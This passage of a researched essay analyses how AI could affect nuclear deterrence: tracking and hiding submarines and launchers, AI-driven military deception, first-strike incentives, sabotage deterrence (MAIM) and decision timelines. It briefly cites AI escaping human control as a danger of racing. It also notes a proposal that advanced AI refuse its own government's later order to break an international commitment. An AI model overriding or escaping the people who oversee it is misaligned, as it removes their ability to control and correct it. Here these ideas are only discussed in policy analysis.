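The attacker does better in peacetime because most of the victim's submarines are in port and its launchers are in their garrisons. Pimpale also thinks the victim would have too little time to launch on warning. Missiles fired from submarines near its coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, but he estimates its leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

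Pimpale regards missile defence as what makes the plan viable, and the table shows why. If the attacker could reliably intercept the missile from one silo it had missed, its chance of success in peacetime would rise from 59 to 78 per cent, which still leaves more than a one-in-five chance of failure.

### What one surviving submarine could do

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and that one escaping submarine would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory. A British submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads, and a Chinese one carries up to 12 missiles. Even 12 missiles, fired quickly from the same area of sea, would be difficult to intercept.

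Specialists disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be pointless, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes an optimistic view that goes further, in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small probability of retaliation is enough.

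The other view, called damage limitation, has long been US government policy. Its supporters think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also argue that American threats to escalate become more credible if an enemy believes the United States can limit the damage.

The two sides are partly comparing a strike with different alternatives. In the example with a 5 per cent chance of total failure, about 0.6 of the ten submarines would survive on average. A leader who was certain that all ten were about to fire might see this as a 94 per cent reduction in the retaliation. A leader at peace would be going from no nuclear attack to a 14 per cent chance of facing at least one surviving submarine.

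### The case that survivability is eroding

Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons have undercut the protection of silos and that a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* adds that the two trends threaten command systems as well as weapons, and that they reinforce each other. For example, an attacker that needed only one warhead per silo instead of two could use the rest against mobile launchers.

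Lieber and Press think this explains why nuclear-armed states have kept competing. If no arsenal could ever become vulnerable, states would have little reason to improve weapons that already deterred everyone. They conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should strengthen its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

Lieber and Press show that the chance of destroying a given target has risen, but not that an attacker could destroy all of them. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines have become vulnerable. Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief based on the original article, also accepts that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge. The argument is therefore strongest for silos, and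 for countries with few submarines or launchers.

An attacker's certainty also depends on how the hidden side responds. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as coevolving. Better sensors might therefore lead to better hiding, leaving the attacker no closer to certainty.

### How AI could help to hide weapons

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, disputes that AI will mainly benefit the side doing the searching. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, he argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

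*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) begins with generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes and another tries to distinguish them from real examples. Each improves by learning from the other's results. The method can produce convincing photographs of people who do not exist, and a military could adapt it to deceive an enemy's sensors with false signatures of launchers or submarines.

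A fake can be useful by confusing the enemy, even if it isn't convincing. Geist and Blumenthal reproduce a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no object that anyone can identify. They suggest that a military could combine decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that neither people nor software could interpret the data from the enemy's sensors. They call AI systems that plan such deceptions "fog of war machines". According to an Insight Turkey review of Geist's book, these machines could also feed false information into the enemy's systems in real time and overwhelm the people trying to use it.

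The side hiding its forces has better data than the side searching for them. It can record its own forces from every angle, while the searcher has to learn from whatever the hider lets it see. Software that detects fakes also needs real examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil these by mixing false signals into its ordinary radio traffic years before a war.

Geist and Blumenthal argue that armies have not relied more on deception, despite its usefulness, partly because people have usually planned it haphazardly. British planners in the Second World War persuaded Germany to expect an invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy, but even they worked unsystematically. Commanders have also been reluctant to divert troops and equipment to a trick that might fail. AI could make the planning more systematic and the fakes cheaper.

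Deception would not have to work often to ruin a disarming strike. Suppose it lowered the attacker's chance of destroying each of 132 launchers from 99.9 to 99 per cent. On average, only about one more launcher would survive, but the chance of destroying them all would fall from 88 to 27 per cent.

Geist and Blumenthal report no tests of these methods against real military sensors, so their case is still largely theoretical. The hider also needs some idea of what the searcher is looking for. For part of the Cold War, Soviet commanders did not know how often American submarines were following theirs, so they had less reason to change their behaviour.

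### RAND's four competitions

The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) examines the contests between hiding and finding, quantity and quality, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. It suggests that the US military use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, independent decisions by local units, and networks that can withstand attack.

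The study compares quantity with quality using Lanchester's square law, a model of battles in which two forces wear each other down. Each side's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example of 300 advanced fighters against 950 cheaper drones, with each fighter nine times as lethal as a drone. The drones win because their strength is 950², or 902,500, while the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000.

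This matters less for a disarming strike than for an ordinary air battle, because the attacker must destroy all of the defender's nuclear weapons, not just win the battle. Cheap machines could still help both sides, since the attacker could search with more drones and the defender could build more decoys.

The RAND researchers expect command to stay divided, with senior officers setting objectives and local units deciding how to achieve them. AI could help both think faster, but each would still know things the other did not. A disarming strike needs unusually tight central coordination because hundreds of weapons have to arrive at nearly the same time, whereas a launcher crew trying to survive can choose its own hiding place.

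According to the study, AI may eventually give defenders the advantage in cyber security by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. An attacker who counted on disrupting the victim's command network would then find fewer ways in. But AI tools that guard a network are also targets, and an enemy who took one over might gain access to everything it protected.

The study's conclusions about hiding resemble Geist's. AI could schedule a unit's movements for gaps between satellite passes, direct decoys, generate false radio traffic, and reveal some real forces to confuse the enemy further. The similarity is not independent support for his book, because RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists him as an author of the study.

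ScienceBlog also reports a mathematical argument about combining data from many sensors, which requires software to work out which sightings belong to the same vehicle. If ten similar lorries appear in one satellite pass and ten in the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them. With twenty in each, there are about 2.4 billion billion. Software can match two sets of sightings efficiently, but matching three or more at once is NP-hard, which means that no known method guarantees the best answer in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

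NP-hardness alone gives a launcher little protection, because it concerns the worst cases, and software often finds good approximate answers to such problems. Missing information is a more basic limit. If two identical lorries enter a tunnel and come out an hour later, no amount of computing can show from the images which one came out first.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive. They stress that the attacker has to overcome every countermeasure at once, including simple ones such as netting, decoys and faster driving. The defender's AI does not have to be as good as the attacker's. The defender may also have nuclear weapons that are not on missiles. Winter-Levy mentions nuclear torpedoes and bombs smuggled into the attacker's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled weapons into Russia to attack its airfields.

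### Whether research could outrun countermeasures

All these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether one country's AI produces a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, the rivals' forces could be vulnerable for a time, even if they would have found a countermeasure a few years later. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, goes further and claims that automated military research could put the United States decades or even centuries ahead.

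Pimpale's more specific estimate of two to five years starts when a country has a sufficient lead in AI, which he expects in the mid-2030s. The AI must be able to do most routine office work and most programming, but it does not have to be superintelligent. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished a build-up lasting two years or more. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because laboratories may guard their secrets better and the country with the best AI could use it to improve its AI faster.

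In a thought experiment from OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues suppose that undersea sensing advances ten times faster. They write that when the last Columbia-class submarine first deployed, the science would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of the submarine's life. The thought experiment illustrates the danger but doesn't show how likely it is.

Since even a very capable AI would have to wait for experiments, Pimpale refers to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If s is the share of a project's time that AI cannot shorten, and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

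S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a new sensor network would normally take ten years, with six spent on design and analysis and four on sea trials and construction. If AI made design and analysis ten times faster, the project would take 4.6 years. Even if they took no time at all, it would still take four. The whole project could be ten times faster only if AI also shortened trials and construction, or if those had made up less than a tenth of the original time. Better simulations could replace some trials, but only for effects that scientists already understood well enough to simulate.

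Militaries would also have to adopt what the researchers produced. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed for the OpenAI paper, thought adoption would matter more than the technology, and compared giving militaries the new technology to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Winter-Levy expects changes in testing, planning and military organisation to take much longer than the breakthrough. A government preparing a disarming strike would have to be especially careful, because a mistake could alert the victim.

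The victim might also see the preparations, since large satellite constellations and sensor networks are hard to hide. Pimpale imagines disguising orbiting nuclear weapons as data centres in space, but accepts that a single spy could expose the plan. He also considers building the system openly, in the hope that the rival would give in without a fight, but that would give the rival time to respond.

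Better analysis of data that a country already collects would be much harder to notice. Winter-Levy points out that an adversary might not know such a breakthrough had happened. This is the most worrying version of the fast-progress argument, because the victim would have no reason to change its behaviour. But better analysis alone would also help the attacker least, because software cannot recover a sound that never reached a sensor or identify a launcher inside a tunnel. Overcoming those limits would require new equipment, which the victim could see.

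Pimpale replies that the attacker's better AI would let it defeat each countermeasure faster than the victim could invent another. This is plausible for software and electronic jamming, but less persuasive for tunnels and decoys. He agrees that a defender could build those fairly quickly, whereas the attacker might design a response in a week and then need years to put it into orbit.

### Why a report of complete success would leave doubt

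Suppose an obedient AI system reports that it has found every Chinese nuclear weapon. Lalwani asks whether an American president would accept this without question and be confident enough to act on it. An obedient system may still have missed some weapons, and its report would not show them.

The attacker could partly check the number of submarines by photographing the ports and counting those that were missing. Mobile launchers would be harder to check, because the enemy might have built some in secret or disguised others as lorries.

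A navy could partly test its tracking system in peacetime by following a submarine through its patrol, predicting when and where it would return, and checking whether it did. But to be 95 per cent confident that the system lost track of fewer than one submarine in a hundred, the navy would need about 300 successes in a row. If the enemy's submarines made 20 patrols a year, this would take 15 years, during which the enemy would probably change its equipment and methods.

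Even a perfect record of tracking submarines would be based on how they behave in peacetime, without any decoys and jamming the enemy was saving for a war. The attacker also could not practise sinking every submarine while striking hundreds of targets on land. It could rehearse cyber attacks on a model of the enemy's command network, but as Winter-Levy notes, the model would only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

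A more capable AI could run better simulations of a disarming strike, find weaknesses in the plan and estimate its own chance of error. Its commanders would then have to decide whether to trust that estimate, with no previous disarming strike to check it against. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers already hear conflicting claims about AI, including that it will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

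If an AI system had a long and almost unbroken record of correct answers in other fields, leaders might eventually accept its 99 per cent estimate that a disarming strike would succeed. They might do so even though the system had never faced an enemy's wartime countermeasures. The enemy could not reliably know how much they trusted the system, so it would have to judge the danger from the satellites, drones and interceptors it could see, and from whatever else it feared they might have.

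## Why governments in control might strike first or build more weapons

A government that expects to be attacked might strike first even if it would miss some enemy weapons, because it would then face retaliation from a damaged arsenal instead of an attack by an intact one. A government might also attack because it expects to be weaker later, or build more weapons because it cannot tell what a rival's AI will be able to do.

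### When striking first costs less than waiting

Suppose a government would lose nothing if peace held, S if the enemy struck first, and F if it struck first itself and suffered the retaliation that followed. It believes there is a probability p that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting has an expected cost of p × S, while striking costs F, so striking pays when:

p > F / S

Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. If S is 100 and F is 90, because most of the enemy's weapons would survive to retaliate, the government should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 90 per cent likely. If better tracking and missile defences cut F to 30, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. A government that put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

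Peace can also be costly, for instance to a government that is losing a conventional war. If that cost is P, Ellsberg's full formula becomes:

p > (F − P) / (S − P)

| Cost of striking first (F) | Threshold if peace costs nothing | Threshold if peace costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 88% |
| 60 | 60% | 50% |
| 30 | 30% | 13% |

*Calculated for S = 100.*

The value of F depends on what a few surviving weapons could do. In the earlier example of a strike on an alerted country, the attacker had a 27 per cent chance of complete success. If any failure were as bad as an enemy first strike, F would be 73. Supporters of damage limitation would put F much lower, so they would strike first at a lower probability of enemy attack.

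Whether the weapons obey is not a term in the inequality, but it can affect p and F. Obedience rules out an enemy launch that nobody ordered, which should lower p a little, but it may also lead commanders to trust their own targeting systems more and so to estimate a lower F.

One side's new weapon can lower the threshold for both. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to place unprotected, slow-to-launch American missiles in Europe. A surprise Soviet attack would have destroyed them easily, so they would hardly have made such an attack worse for the Soviet Union. But they would have made an American first strike more effective, lowering F for the United States and raising S for the Soviet Union.

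An AI system that tracks mobile launchers would have a similar effect, since it is far more useful before the launchers fire than after. Suppose such an American system raised the harm to China of being struck first from 100 to 150, because China might lose its ability to retaliate, and left the harm to China of striking first at 90. China's threshold for striking first would fall from 90 to 60 per cent, even though its own weapons had not changed.

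Ellsberg preferred measures that protected a state's forces without improving its ability to strike first, such as missile submarines and hardened or mobile missiles. AI that helps a launcher crew hide would be another such measure.

### How one side's fear increases the other's

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. An invented example shows how this might happen. Two governments each see a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Each also knows that the other is afraid, and that a frightened enemy may strike. If each adds half of the other's fear to its own, the estimate rises from 10 per cent to 15, then to 17.5, and settles at 20. If b is the initial fear and k is the share that each side adds, the final level is:

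p = b / (1 − k)

If each side added 80 per cent of the other's fear instead of half, the estimate would settle at 50 per cent rather than 20. Neither estimate would justify a strike if the threshold were 90 per cent, but the higher one would if the threshold were 30.

The share k also depends on the thresholds. A government has little reason to worry about a nervous enemy if it knows that the enemy would strike first only when 90 per cent sure of being attacked. Ellsberg therefore thought that reciprocal fear mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low.

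Governments also base p on data from their warning systems, which involve the same trade-off as submarine detection. In an example from Schelling's *The strategy of conflict*, reducing the chance of mistaking an attacking plane for a seagull increases the chance of mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane. A government that fears a disarming strike will probably prefer false alarms to missed attacks. Ellsberg warned that if the critical risk were low enough, even the ambiguous signals that every warning system occasionally produces could make a strike look rational.

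### Why rational governments might still wait

The example of spreading fear assumes that a frightened government may strike. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) analysed crises in which rational states never strike, even though striking first has an advantage. He concluded that this advantage is only one of several factors that interact to produce stability, and that earlier theory had focused too narrowly on it.

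Such crises can stay peaceful partly because governments can back down. Suppose that conceding the dispute would leave a government 20 units worse off but end the danger of war, while striking first would leave it 30 units worse off. The government should then concede rather than strike, however likely it thinks an attack is. This reasoning fails if the enemy might attack even after a concession, or if conceding would be worse than striking first. A government might well believe that conceding would be worse if it thought its survival was at stake.

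More than two rivals make the conditions for stability harder to meet. Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, showed that with M nuclear superpowers a crisis is completely stable if the threshold for striking exceeds:

(M − 1) / M

With three powers, the threshold has to be above two thirds. The 90 per cent threshold in the first example meets this condition, but the 30 per cent threshold does not. A crisis that fails the condition might still end peacefully, since Powell's result only guarantees stability when the condition is met. But any given fall in F is more worrying with three leading nuclear powers than with two.

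Better defences can raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody overestimates them. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail in a crisis. A state that would lose 20 by backing down, 100 in a nuclear strike and nothing by prevailing would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. If missile defences cut the loss from a nuclear strike to 50, it would accept up to 40 per cent.

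Powell concluded that unless American missile defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder. The same could be true of AI that finds most but not all of an enemy's missiles. Even a government that understood the AI's limits perfectly would have a reason to take more risks.

### Preventive attack and promises about the future

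If the cost of peace rises above F, Ellsberg's threshold falls below zero, and striking is better than waiting even if no enemy attack is coming. This is the argument for a preventive attack, which a government launches because it expects to be worse off later.

The underlying problem is that a state may be unable to make a believable promise not to exploit a military advantage. Suppose a weaker state sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival's AI will make a disarming strike possible, and an 80 per cent chance that the rival would then use this advantage to impose terms that leave the weaker state worse off by 100 units. Its expected loss from staying at peace is 40 units. If the rival could make a believable promise that cut the 80 per cent chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 5, and both sides might prefer that to war. But once the rival had the advantage, nothing would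 force it to keep its promise, and a later government might not feel bound by it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that preventive war is particularly plausible if states cannot credibly commit not to use AI for domination. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most capable people at all cognitive tasks.

Obedient AI does not solve this problem, because it would also obey an order to break the promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments. To do this, the AI would have to refuse a later order from its own government to break them, or the two rivals would have to control it together.

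A temporary lead can also tempt the leading state to strike first. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that the first country to develop AGI might attack before its rivals caught up. Its rivals would then fear its advantage, and the leader would fear losing it.

A nuclear attack would usually be a poor way for the weaker state to escape. If striking first meant a loss of 90, an expected loss of 40 from staying at peace would lower its threshold for striking only from 90 to 83 per cent. Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the other side's programme. But they add that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis,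 to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan adds to this risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a possible cause of war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage might stop a rival's AI programme at much less risk than a nuclear strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on this possibility, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage its project. The rivals could begin with covert operations to degrade the training of its models and go as far as physical attacks on its data centres.

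In a passage reproduced in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's powerful AI would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The state would therefore have a reason to sabotage the AI even if it were sure that the AI would obey the rival.

Mazarr, of RAND, does not find the threat credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to attack, because progress comes in many small steps and intelligence about it is unreliable. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could probably prevent their attack. Each side would therefore have to watch the other constantly and might act on a misreading.

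Whether sabotage is worth the risk depends heavily on how well it works. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the weaker state expects a loss of 40 from its rival's AI and thinks sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear war, which would mean a loss of 100. If sabotage would end the programme, the expected loss falls to 20, so sabotage looks attractive. If it would only halve the danger, the total is about 40 and the weaker state gains almost nothing. The United States and China would also each have to guess how the other saw these odds.

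Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on each side having retaliatory forces that the other could not destroy, whereas under MAIM it would depend on a standing threat to attack first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence on them, stay roughly level in AI and make their societies more resilient.

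*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also relies on resilience. It draws on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry, and proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

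Protected data centres would reduce the reward for sabotage, much as missile submarines reduce the reward for a surprise nuclear attack. But if only the United States protected its data centres, China would lose one of its few ways to stop an American lead, and might conclude that the United States was preparing to use that lead. The second half of the strategy matters more for stability, provided that both countries adopt it, because a state that expects to survive its rival's AI has less need to destroy that AI.

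Leaders may choose their approach based on how much they expect a state to gain from having advanced AI first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who expected the first state to gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response and were prepared to bypass the US government's usual procedures. An exercise cannot show what a president would do, but the participants were responding to the same scenario, so their disagreement came largely from what they expected AI to do.

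### Building weapons before the threat exists

Governments can begin an arms race long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike, because new submarines and missiles take years to build. If Russian and Chinese planners waited for proof that a rival's AI could find their mobile launchers, it would be too late to build new weapons in response.

A simple calculation shows how strongly this uncertainty can affect the size of an arsenal. If a state wants A warheads to reach their targets, a share s of its arsenal would survive a first strike, and enemy interceptors would stop a share d of the warheads it then fired, it needs:

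N = A / (s(1 − d))

| Share surviving a first strike | Needed if interceptors stop none | Needed if interceptors stop half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250 | 500 |
| 10% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 5,000 |

*Warheads needed for 50, on average, to reach their targets.*

Suppose planners think that a tenth of their weapons would survive an attack, but see a one-in-five chance that AI will mean only a twentieth survive. If they plan for the worse case, they will build 1,000 warheads instead of 500, against a system that will probably never work. Their rival will see the 500 extra warheads and may not know why they were built. If the rival responds with more interceptors or better sensors, it will confirm the fear that led the planners to build them.

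AI makes worst-case planning more likely because it is hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that states can count ships, planes and nuclear weapons and estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres, but cannot easily tell how capable the rival's AI is or how it would perform in battle. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and AI Frontiers argues that both imaginary gaps contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Reconnaissance eventually showed that the missiles were not there, but it would be much harder to show that a rival lacks a good program for recognising missile launchers.

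Untested claims about AI can also influence planners. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) writes that AI combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones now makes it possible to track and destroy submarines and many missiles that were previously out of reach. The technical studies of sonar and radar do not support such a general claim, but a Chinese planner who read it from a professor emeritus at Yale could not safely ignore it. Bracken also argues that competition over new technology is unusually unpredictable, because the technology's performance is so uncertain at first and rivals soon copy or counter any advantage. Governments therefore spend more on research to stay ahead and to watch one another.

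The race to develop AI has a similar structure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They give an example in which each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

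Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases the danger even to the winner and makes the other side more likely to race. One of the main dangers they cite is AI that escapes human control. If AI reliably obeys, that danger disappears and racing looks more attractive, though the danger of preventive war remains. A mathematical model from RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration even when the perceived risks include uncontrolled AI, so the incentive would presumably be stronger without that risk.

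### What might explain China's build-up

China's nuclear expansion is a partial test of these ideas. Li assumed China had about 20 mobile launchers in 2007. It had an estimated 132 in January 2026, and it now also has 320 silos.

Fear of an American first strike would explain much of this. The silos give an attacker many more targets, though they do not hide anything. Aiming two warheads at each would use 640 of the roughly 1,370 that the United States has on its ballistic missiles. Fear of missile defence would also explain the growth, since a larger force leaves more surviving missiles to overwhelm the interceptors. The American Physical Society has warned that planned interceptors would far outnumber China's surviving missiles, so this concern is reasonable, and it does not depend on AI.

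Other explanations are unrelated to survival. China may want a larger arsenal to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan, or because it thinks a great power should have one. Some of its intermediate-range missiles have a nuclear role, which is at least as consistent with planning for a regional war as with a fear of being disarmed. The armed forces and weapons manufacturers may also have gained enough money and influence to build weapons they had long wanted.

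AI that can find hidden weapons is the weakest explanation for the silos. It would make mobile launchers and submarines more vulnerable, but an attacker already knows where the silos are. A government that expected its hidden weapons to be found might build silos as a substitute, but it might equally spend more on tunnels, decoys and quieter submarines. Leaders must also have decided to build the silos years before they were ready, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

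China also appears to store most of its warheads away from its missiles. If it feared that a surprise attack might come at any moment, it would probably have put many more of them on missiles. Beijing may instead be preparing for a danger it expects later, which would fit worst-case planning, or it may be slowly pursuing status.

Specialists also disagree about how Beijing sees the competition over AI. AI Frontiers describes leadership in AI as a non-negotiable priority for China, whose latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve it. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking find no sign that officials expect a sudden, severe disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The build-up is therefore good evidence that states enlarge their arsenals when they may doubt that enough weapons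 would survive an attack, but weak evidence that AI has caused them to enlarge them.

### Whether secure states can ignore a rival's lead

If a state's ability to retaliate is secure, F stays close to S, and no plausible fear of attack would make a first strike worthwhile. A rival's lead in AI would also threaten that state much less. The political scientist James Fearon defends this reasoning in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Rendall and colleagues report his argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to improve the methods used against those forces enough to overcome this protection.

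China's history supports Fearon's argument. AI Frontiers notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. China did so for decades with far fewer. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that speculative methods meant to disable an entire arsenal, such as tiny drones that block missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads able to retaliate. If so, the United States could improve its sensors and interceptors considerably without China having to respond to every step.

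Goldstein and Salib agree that a state with a secure ability to retaliate would not lose everything by losing the AI race. Its rival would not "rule the world", because it could not safely invade a country that could still destroy it. But nuclear threats are not credible in every dispute. The United States, for example, could hardly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The state with better AI might therefore win conventional wars elsewhere, and the loser of the race could lose influence abroad while still being able to defend its own territory.

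This reasoning holds only if leaders believe it. Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to act in a crisis. Goldstein and Salib expect a government that doubted it could retaliate to take dangerous precautions, such as giving more people the authority to launch or building systems that fire automatically. A weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and damage the climate for everyone, since no missile defence could stop that. A state might choose these steps over buying more warheads because they are cheaper and quicker.

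### Whether an imbalance can keep the peace

Some strategists think a clear advantage for one side makes war less likely. In 1960 Herman Kahn argued that if the United States could strike first and suffer only tolerable losses, the Soviet Union would avoid serious provocations short of a nuclear attack. Ellsberg disagreed, partly because the same advantage would make Soviet leaders fear an American strike.

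Instability might also deter conventional war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which incentives to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically reduce the chance that a conventional war begins, because governments avoid small wars that they think could easily become nuclear. The risk of nuclear war then depends on both how likely a conventional war is and how likely it is to turn nuclear. Suppose a stable balance gives a 10 per cent chance of conventional war and a 2 per cent chance that such a war turns nuclear. The chance of nuclear war is then 0.2 per cent. If instability cut the chance of conventional war to 2 per cent but raised the chance of escalation to 20 per cent, the chance of nuclear war would double to 0.4 per cent, although there would be far fewer wars. If it raised the chance of escalation to only 5 per cent, the chance of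 nuclear war would fall to 0.1 per cent.

The historical evidence does not show which case is more realistic. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) reports that some studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect on the outcome of crises, while others have found a limited or substantial effect. It attributes the disagreement to crises following different logics, so nuclear superiority may help in some and not in others. In a later model by Powell, the challenger uses less military power the more likely it is that the defender cares more about the dispute, which suggests that resolve limits what a stronger challenger can do with its strength.

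An advantage in AI would be hard to use for this kind of deterrence. Missiles and aircraft carriers deter an enemy partly because the enemy can see them. A program that finds hidden launchers cannot deter anyone who does not know that it works, but if its owner demonstrates it, the enemy can hide its launchers differently. The owner would gain most in a war by keeping the program secret, and rivals would then have to guess whether it existed.

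## How AI shortens or lengthens the time to decide

A government needs time to weigh striking against waiting. After a warning of attack, how much time it has depends on how soon the missiles will land, how quickly people can check the warning and send an order, and whether the country's own weapons would survive if its leader waited.

### A budget for the minutes after a launch

Suppose a leader wants to be able to fire back before enemy warheads land. The time left for the decision itself is:

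D = T − (d + a + c + o + x)

T is the flight time of the incoming missile. The terms in brackets are the minutes that everything else takes:

- d, detection, lasts until satellites report the launch.
- a, assessment, is the time analysts need to judge whether the report is real and where the missiles are going.
- c, conference, is the time it takes to reach the leader, connect the advisers and explain the options.
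- o, order, is the time it takes to confirm the leader's identity and put the order into code.
- x, transmission, covers sending the order and getting the missiles out of their silos.

| Stage | 30-minute flight | 30-minute flight, with AI | 10-minute flight, rushed | 10-minute flight, rushed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Conference | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
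| Order | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Transmission and launch | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Left for the leader | 13 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

*Invented stage times, in minutes.*

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, while one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 or less. American Pershing II missiles in Europe gave Soviet leaders similarly little time to respond in the 1980s. The stages in the first column add up to 17 minutes, close to Pimpale's minimum of 15. At that pace, warheads from a submarine 10 minutes away would land seven minutes before the attacked country could launch its own missiles. Even if people rushed every stage, the leader would have one minute to decide.

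AI would save the most time in assessment. Horowitz argues that recognizing a launch faster could give a leader time to deliberate instead of reacting by instinct. But analysts who want radar to confirm a satellite's detection of a launch must wait for the missiles to rise above the radar's horizon, however good their software is. AI would also save little time in sending a launch order. The American system already delivers the order automatically once a person starts it.

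These savings are small compared with the time an enemy can take away by launching from closer. With AI, the leader in the table has 17 minutes against an intercontinental missile but only two against a missile from a nearby submarine.

Warning before a launch could save much more time. Software that detected submarines leaving port or crews loading bombers might give a government hours or days of notice. But such signs are easier to misread than a launch, because governments also prepare for war when they fear an attack.

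### Faster wars and exposed forces

Militaries want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent can respond. Horowitz describes how this could affect nuclear decisions even if AI had no role in nuclear weapons systems. Leaders who feared losing a conventional war within hours might doubt that they would have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use, and might then adopt launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Faster missiles create the same pressure, but AI also creates a temptation to leave some of the judgement to software.

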